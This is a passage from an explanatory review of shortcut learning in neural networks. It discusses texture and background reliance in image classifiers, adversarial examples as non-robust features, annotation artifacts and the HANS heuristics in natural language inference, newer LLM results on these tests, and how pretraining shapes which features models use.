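The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. People also lost most from the finer shuffle, but much less than the network did. A modern training recipe, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, more than doubled how much accuracy the same architecture kept. Not all networks showed this improvement, and EfficientNet kept 24.0%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape.

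Comparisons down a column are sound because every observer faced the same alteration, but comparisons along a row are less reliable because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, whereas the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates seams that don't occur in photographs, a limitation they acknowledge. Each shuffled square was about 37 pixels wide, and a BagNet with 33-pixel patches had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time. Squares of that size evidently hold a good deal of information, so part of the ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy may come from the seams rather than the loss of shape.

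### Two further rounds

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise the shape and texture cues in the 2019 images. They measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People's strong preference for shape is less surprising if they often cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be.

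They also criticise the shape bias score because a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Hermann and colleagues' results include an example. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for its counterpart trained with ordinary labels. It named the shape only slightly more often (14.2% of images against 13.5%), and nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from naming the texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%).

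A third fault is that the score restricts the network to 16 categories. If the network ranks "rabbit" first among all 1,000 classes and "cat" second, the test records "cat". When all 1,000 classes were allowed, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images on average, and the texture in 21%.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images that each show one cue. Ten classes are ones that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten are ones they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right label among all its predictions, so a first place counts 1 and a second place ½. Texture made up 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's total sensitivity on these images, whereas its texture preference on the old images was 0.77. The two figures measure different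 things, because the cues no longer compete within a picture. The new figure also depends on which twenty classes the researchers chose.

They fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for relying on ratios. The first complaint has some support, because the filter leaves half the texture in place. The second is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues divide a network's accuracy after an alteration by its accuracy before, rather than dividing shape by texture, and they also report the original accuracy.

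The unequal strength of the alterations is the subject of Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(clean pictures)

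Zero damage means the categories are as distinct as before. The next comparison was between blur, which weakens texture, and a distortion that bends the picture smoothly without leaving seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under the distortion, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but the matching may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with a different distortion. When they first tried one setting each of blur and the new distortion, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under the distortion. The ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under the distortion. Blur also softens outlines, and one of their two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value in blurred pictures.

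"Shape" can mean an object's local contours or its overall layout. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated sixteen square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, along with many similar pairs. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, only the arrangement distinguishes them. A model scores a point if it names both objects correctly, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1.2% of the time. Training on stylised pictures greatly increased networks' shape bias but hardly changed this score, so these networks probably learned to follow local contours rather than the layout of the whole object. Some large pretrained models, however, came close to human scores.

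Part of the 2019 claim has held up. When shape and texture conflict in images of this kind, networks with standard ImageNet training follow texture much more often than people do, although faults in the images and the score make the size of the gap uncertain. Changes to the training data can reverse this preference, so convolution does not make it inevitable. Researchers do not yet know whether the same networks need texture more than shape in ordinary photographs, because results so far depend on which distortion they use.

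### When texture is the right cue

If a network relies on texture, that is a shortcut only if the intended rule ignores texture, and it is hard to say that it does. Texture is more closely tied to an object than background is, since a cow keeps its hide when it leaves the grass. Cats with elephant skin do not occur outside the laboratory, and Geirhos and colleagues told the participants who classified such images that there was no right or wrong answer.

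In some tasks, texture nearly defines the class. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. Smoothing the texture reduced performance most on the aerial and satellite images, where classes such as fields and residential areas are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are greyscale.

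ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and Hermann and colleagues suggested that telling them apart requires texture. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters sample a wider area, which favours shape. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and only their last layer was retrained for each new task.

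| Task | Standard network | Shape-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Cartoon faces | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The shape-biased network did modestly better on drawings but much worse on dogs. Sawada and colleagues attribute the loss on dogs to weaker use of texture. The cause seems more complicated, because in their own tests the network did just as well on a data set made up entirely of textures. Its wide filters may have missed fine detail of every sort, including the shape of an ear.

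Whatever the exact cause, the same network was better for one task and much worse for another. In this case, whether a preference for texture is a shortcut or a useful inductive bias seems to depend on how well it suits the task. It hurts performance on sketches but helps with images of farmland or spaniels.

### Objects and their backgrounds

There is less reason to include background than texture in the intended rule, because background is not part of the object. A network can still come to depend on it, as in the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, where errors more than doubled at new sites. A fixed camera photographs nearly the same scene every time, and each site had its own mix of species, so a network can use the scene to predict the animal. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so a change in species is unlikely to explain the errors. Even when the task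 was made easier by cropping the pictures and counting a burst of frames as correct if the network got any one of them right, the error rose from 5.52% at old sites to 12.06% at new ones.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and placed them on other backgrounds to study the effect of the background alone. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, so random guessing is right about 11% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures of the nine classes.

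| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The effect of the background is the difference between the second and third rows, 6.0 points for one network and 14.3 for the other. Across all the architectures, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training helped. Training on finer classes reduced the effect by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it.

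Networks trained only on backgrounds still classified 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly. The researchers also found, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

They also report that standard networks "require" the background for about 35% of pictures, meaning that the network recognised the original but failed once the object was placed on a random background. "Require" is too strong, because a random background can mislead the network as well as remove useful cues. Cutting and pasting also reduces accuracy, since the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost about 14 points even when the new background came from the right class.

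Training on objects with random backgrounds removed most of the dependence on the background. It raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original pictures. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs carry information that a network loses by ignoring them.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured both the benefit and the harm of backgrounds in 35 more recent models. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 points. With the object painted out and only the background left, six representative models still picked the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000 classes 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

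They then pasted objects onto backgrounds that suited them less and less, ranking the backgrounds by how far apart trained classifiers place the object's class and the class the background came from. Accuracy fell in every model, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The result depends on how distance is measured, since the curve looked different with distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The drop is also an average, and against some backgrounds, more often scenes of human life than of nature, accuracy rose with distance.

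A network can detect an object and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues examined the internal workings of a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines information from them into a single summary, which it uses to make the final decision. In some of its errors, many patches contained evidence for the right object but the summary did not reflect it. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they analysed. Those errors came from how the model combined the evidence rather than from the features it had learned.

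People use context too. Xiao and colleagues note that people can need the background to recognize an object that is blurred or distorted. Similarly, biologists who label camera-trap pictures look at a clearer frame from the same burst when an animal is hard to make out. But networks appear to rely on the background more than people do. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks were far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures after the object had been removed.

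A model can use the background more and still be less vulnerable to it. Among the ImageNet models that Xiao and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. Using the pasture to tell a cow from a bison might be sensible when fog obscures the animal, but it is harmful if the pasture overrides the features of a clearly visible animal.

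### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can see texture and background, but networks can also use patterns that people do not notice. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, are evidence of this. An altered picture of a dog looks the same to a person as the original, but the network may call it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alteration often changes something that does predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as a malfunction.

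They treat a feature as a function f(x) of the picture, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robust if it still does so after the worst alteration δ that an attacker may make,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test.

A feature can be highly predictive yet invisible. Suppose a small colour picture has 3,072 random values, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. The sign of any single value indicates the class only 52% of the time. But the sum of all the values averages about 154 in one class and −154 in the other, with a standard deviation of 55, so its sign is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who moves each value by 0.1 towards the other class reverses the average sum, so its sign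 is wrong 99.7% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They altered each picture from CIFAR-10 slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. A new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The small alterations must have contained information that also holds for unaltered pictures.

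Some of that information could have leaked into features that people can see, and another researcher later found that such a leak accounts for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment makes leakage a much less likely explanation. In this version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible features then predicted the training labels perfectly, and a network that learned them would get ordinary pictures wrong. The new network still scored 43.7% on them.

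Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept only the features used by a network that resists such attacks. A network given standard training on that set had good accuracy and considerable resistance to the attacks. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

Some adversarial examples use predictive features, while others exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some predictive patterns look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with patterns that people recognise, while others are artefacts of the data set.

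These features complicate any definition of a shortcut. They remain predictive in new photographs from the same source, so by the criterion of generalisability they are not spurious until an attacker alters the images. By the criterion of human-likeness, they are spurious even without an attacker. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such patterns to sort objects if they could see them. There seems to be little reason for people not to use a pattern that reflects the object itself, but they would have good reason to reject an artefact of how the pictures were collected.

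Designers can discourage non-robust features through adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst alterations an attacker could make. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior on the features the network learns. In their mathematical model, the prior can lower accuracy on unaltered data because it makes the network less sensitive to information that is useful there. The reason to accept lower accuracy is that people want two pictures that look the same to them to receive the same answer, which the ordinary loss does not require.

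## Word overlap and cue words in language understanding

Shortcuts in text often consist of ordinary words that anyone can read, unlike the pixel patterns behind adversarial examples. Researchers have studied them most closely in natural language inference (NLI), where a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels to indicate whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

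Suppose the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must be true, so it is labeled entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" may or may not be true, so it is labeled neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" conflicts with the premise, so it is labeled contradiction. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

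### Answering without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. The classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a later collection with text from several genres, it labelled 53.9% correctly, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

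The clues came from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and the workers developed time-saving habits. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose, a reason or an adjective like "tall". For contradictions, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described the people as sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions were about dogs.

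The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Workers also seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses, every word came from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

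Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten data sets. Their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two data sets for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They counted 52 uses of the word "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions. On three of the five data sets where people only labelled ready-made sentence pairs, the model learned nothing useful from the hypotheses.

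A model can also succeed without the premise by using general knowledge about the world. One of the ten data sets covers the properties of participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result of 80.6% for a model that read both sentences. General knowledge could supply the answers, since experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias because it reflects a real regularity, though it still defeats the purpose of testing what follows from a premise.

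To test whether models given both sentences used the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports this, although hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons. But a model that used only these cues would have done very badly on the hard pairs, so the models must also have learned something from comparing the two sentences.

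Cue words also affect how quickly models learn. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, studied a Chinese data set in which models decide whether two questions mean the same. They called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of its examples had the same label. Training loss fell faster on examples with biased words, and these words contributed more to the models' predictions than randomly chosen ones. Some of these correlations must be accidental, because if two labels are equally common, a word that is unrelated to the label and occurs in three examples has a one in four chance of getting the same label every time.

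Deleting the easy examples does not reliably solve the problem. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts one of the other two labels. The model may also have needed the deleted examples to learn useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

### HANS and its three heuristics

Entailed hypotheses share words with their premises more often than other hypotheses do, so a model could learn to predict entailment from the overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests whether models use three rules of this kind.

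| Heuristic: assume entailment if the hypothesis is | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence: an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
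| Constituent: a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. To keep the results for each heuristic separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure no pair written for a broader heuristic also fell under a narrower one.

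They generated the pairs from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V,

where N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs per template, HANS contains 30,000 pairs. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that MNLI's training set contains at least 50 times in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment.

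The researchers expected models to adopt the heuristics because the MNLI training data mostly agree with them.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Right when it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. Without those 133 pairs, the overlap heuristic is right 94% of the time.

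McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The decomposable attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT had been trained on a huge amount of text before its training on MNLI. The models scored between 93% and 100% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer. The table shows their accuracy on MNLI and on the HANS pairs where each heuristic fails.

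| Model | MNLI | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that could not understand these sentences and guessed would score about 50%. Scores close to zero mean that the models answered "entailment" almost every time, as the heuristics predict. BERT was right about half the time on clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", but scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

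People found HANS harder than MNLI but made a different pattern of errors than models did. Crowd workers averaged 76% and were about as accurate on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

How badly the models fail depends partly on the test. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably", so a wrong answer may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The MNLI scores may be inflated, because cues such as a missing negation can reveal the answer in that dataset.

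### What the models' priors contributed

All four models learned from the same MNLI pairs, so differences between them give some evidence about their inductive biases. Of the three models without pretraining, SPINN did best on cases where the subsequence and constituent heuristics fail. On clauses introduced by words like "unless", it scored 29%, while DA scored 14% and ESIM scored 2%. On sentences joined by "or", it scored 20%, and the other two scored 3% or less. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that SPINN could use it because of its bias toward grammatical structure.

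The benefit was small, and SPINN had the lowest accuracy of the models both on MNLI and on constituent pairs where the heuristic works (93%). The models also differ in more than their use of parse trees, so the comparison only suggests that the trees were responsible.

BERT's errors seem to come from the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires it to tell subjects from objects. It probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference.

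To test the role of the training data, the researchers added 30,000 pairs with the same structure as HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Because it ignores word order, it cannot distinguish "the doctors visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctors", however many examples it is trained on. The other models could represent the intended rule but had not learned it from the original data.

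To check whether the models had simply memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty sentence types and testing the model on those. BERT scored 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, even though the extra training had included none. But the extra training sometimes taught BERT a new shortcut. When the only passives it included were ones whose hypothesis did not follow, BERT scored 0% on passives whose hypothesis did follow. It also scored 0% in the reverse case.

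Some of the improvement carried over to a separate data set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Arguments about Google

Cue words could also produce a high score on a task that seemed to require reasoning. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

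In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on 1,210 such arguments. Its best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. This surprised them, because the task depends on background knowledge that the data do not supply. They then gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or reason, and its best run still scored 71%.

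The strongest cue was the word "not". In 64% of the arguments, exactly one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. A model that chose the warrant with "not" in those cases and guessed in the rest would score about 57%. On the test set, where "not" was less reliable, the same rule would score about 52%. BERT must therefore have combined many weaker cues. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did and had learned when to ignore the word.

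To balance the cues, a revised test adds a second version of each argument, in which the claim is negated (for example, to "Google is a harmful monopoly") and the other warrant becomes the correct one. Each warrant is then correct in one version and wrong in the other, so a model cannot choose between them by wording alone. BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run scored 53%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, and that cues accounted for all of its original 77%. Their calculation is imprecise because it adds the gains that BERT's best runs made when it also saw the reason or the claim, even though typical runs in those conditions did worse than with the warrants alone. The balanced test is stronger evidence, and it shows that this training did not teach BERT to connect a claim with its warrant, though it leaves open whether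 a larger set of balanced examples could have.

### Features that are needed but not sufficient

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets "not" will make mistakes, but so will a model that cannot detect "not" at all. The two tests that Joshi and colleagues use to separate irrelevant features from necessary ones rest on two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a feature x and a label y, they are

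PN = P(changing x would change the label | x is present and the label is y)

PS = P(adding x would make the label y | x is absent and the label is not y).

PN is the probability of necessity and PS is the probability of sufficiency, both averaged over the contexts where the feature might appear. Irrelevant features have a low PN and a low PS, while "not" has a high PN and a low PS for contradiction.

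Word overlap, like the word "not", can affect whether one sentence entails another but doesn't settle it. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Overlap is only usually necessary, because a synonym can replace a shared word without breaking the entailment. It is also not sufficient, because a hypothesis such as "The doctor paid the actor" can take all its words from the premise and reverse the roles.

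Joshi and colleagues measure how spurious a feature is by 1 − PS. They acknowledge that this measure makes almost every word somewhat spurious, since context can change the effect of nearly anything. This is close to Gardner and colleagues' claim about single-word correlations, but the two groups disagree about what a model should do with such features.

In their removal experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared overlap with an irrelevant feature they had added, two exclamation marks at the end of some MNLI hypotheses. They trained RoBERTa-large on data in which neither feature predicted the label. Then they removed each feature from the network's internal representations by repeatedly finding and deleting the direction that best revealed it. Removing the exclamation marks did little harm, but removing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, the pairs that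 a correction is supposed to help.

The harm arises because a necessary feature affects the label in combination with others. If a network can no longer detect "not", it can't distinguish "good" from "not good" or learn that they have opposite meanings. The same applies to overlap, since a model has to detect that two sentences contain the same words before it can check whether those words play the same roles.

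Balancing the data is less destructive, but a necessary feature still matters afterward. When Joshi and colleagues trained the network only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, and a low-overlap pair that northern Canada is cold. When the experiment used exclamation marks instead of word overlap, accuracy hardly differed between the corresponding groups.

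Word overlap also remained easy to detect in networks' representations after balancing and two other corrections. Finding a suspect feature there is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, because a network that follows the intended rule also needs that feature.

### How newer models do

The 2018 and 2019 results describe models that learned the task from SNLI, MNLI or the argument data. BERT still fails in the same way when trained on MNLI as it was then. In 2026, *UNMASK* reported scores of about 10%, 1% and 5% on cases where the three HANS heuristics fail, although such scores vary between training runs. Large language models can attempt the task from an instruction alone, without learning the habits of MNLI's crowd workers from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs.

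In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that some of these models largely avoided the heuristics and others did not. On sentence pairs where the overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics fail, GPT-4 scored 100%, 73.5% and 80% respectively, while the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%. Giving GPT-3.5 three worked examples from MNLI lowered its scores on all three types of pair, including a drop from 40.2% to 9.3% on the constituent pairs.

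GPT-4 also seemed vulnerable to negation. When Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of this loss may not be due to negation, because the premise does not mention colours and a strict reader could call an entailed hypothesis neutral once the clause is added.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, without any training on the task, scored 82% on HANS overall and 91% on MNLI. BERT, after training on MNLI, scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o's HANS score is above the 76% that crowd workers averaged in 2019 and below the linguists' 97%.

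HANS and MNLI have been public for years, so their examples may have been in language models' pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, therefore tested eight models on new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. All eight models, including one with only 7 billion parameters, scored at least 98% on the MNLI-style pairs and between 93% and 98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can draw the inference without the familiar cues.

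The models can also still use the cues. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, but only 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "no", all seven models tested this way kept less of that accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free ones (62% to 74%). The comparison used 316 pairs, most of which only one volunteer had checked, and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern was the same in every model.

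Memorisation does not seem to explain the pattern either, because no model could have seen the new pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a high MNLI score is not enough to tell which method a model used, since cues and real inference produce many of the same answers.

What a model has learned about a subject can also let it answer without using the evidence. In BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, each yes-or-no question comes with passages of evidence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although a simple classifier found no useful cues in the questions. The models had most likely already learned many of the answers. Relying on that knowledge is a shortcut in a test of whether a model can read evidence, but someone with a medical question would want the model to use it.

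## What pretraining adds: better features and new shortcuts

The models that answered biomedical questions without the evidence had most likely learned the answers during pretraining, the long training stage before any particular task. In this stage, a language model predicts hidden or upcoming words in a huge body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct predictions are words already in it. Designers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task.

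Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, which act as an inductive bias that the network learned from data. A correlation in the web text used for pretraining therefore becomes part of the prior for the new task. Pretraining has much of its effect by changing which features are easy to extract before fine-tuning begins.

### From detecting a feature to preferring it

A pretrained network may be able to detect a grammatical feature but still rely on a surface feature. To distinguish what a network can detect from what it tends to use, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks. Each task pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, and a rule based on either feature fits the training data perfectly. In one task, the label is 1 if the main verb is in the "-ing" form, as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but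 not "Cats who are eating mice purr". In the training data, every sentence with label 1 contains the word "the", and no other sentence does. The test sentences reverse this link, so the network's answers show which rule it learned.

Warstadt and colleagues trained twelve RoBERTa networks from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. In control tasks where only one feature predicted the label, most of the networks learned the grammatical features almost perfectly, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four.

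When both rules fitted the training examples, the networks pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly learned the surface rule. RoBERTa-base often learned the grammatical rule but still used the surface rule much of the time. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples, sentences in which only the grammatical rule gave the right label.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
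|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | None in some tasks, 0.1% in others |

The preference also depended on the surface feature. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the", even when that word predicted every label, but it tended to rely on capitalisation. Ten counterexamples in 10,000 examples were enough to switch it from a rule about capital letters to one about irregular past-tense verbs.

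The networks differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. The researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller training sets, and RoBERTa-base was pretrained on news and web pages, while the others had only Wikipedia and self-published books. Still, the ability to detect grammatical features clearly came before a preference for using them. Networks pretrained on 100 million words could detect all four features, two of which took far less text, but the preference appeared only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

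### Extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that this delay occurs because a network may contain a feature in a form that a classifier needs many examples to detect. They called how easily a classifier can detect a feature its "extractability", which is similar to availability but measured on a pretrained network.

The measure comes from information theory. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the network and a set of sentences, but only the sender knows which sentences have the feature. The sender transmits these labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total number of bits is the minimum description length:

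MDL = Σₖ −log₂ p(labels in block k | classifier trained on the earlier blocks).

If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts the labels well, and the later blocks add almost nothing to the description length (MDL). The extractability of an intended feature t relative to a shortcut feature s is MDL(s)/MDL(t).

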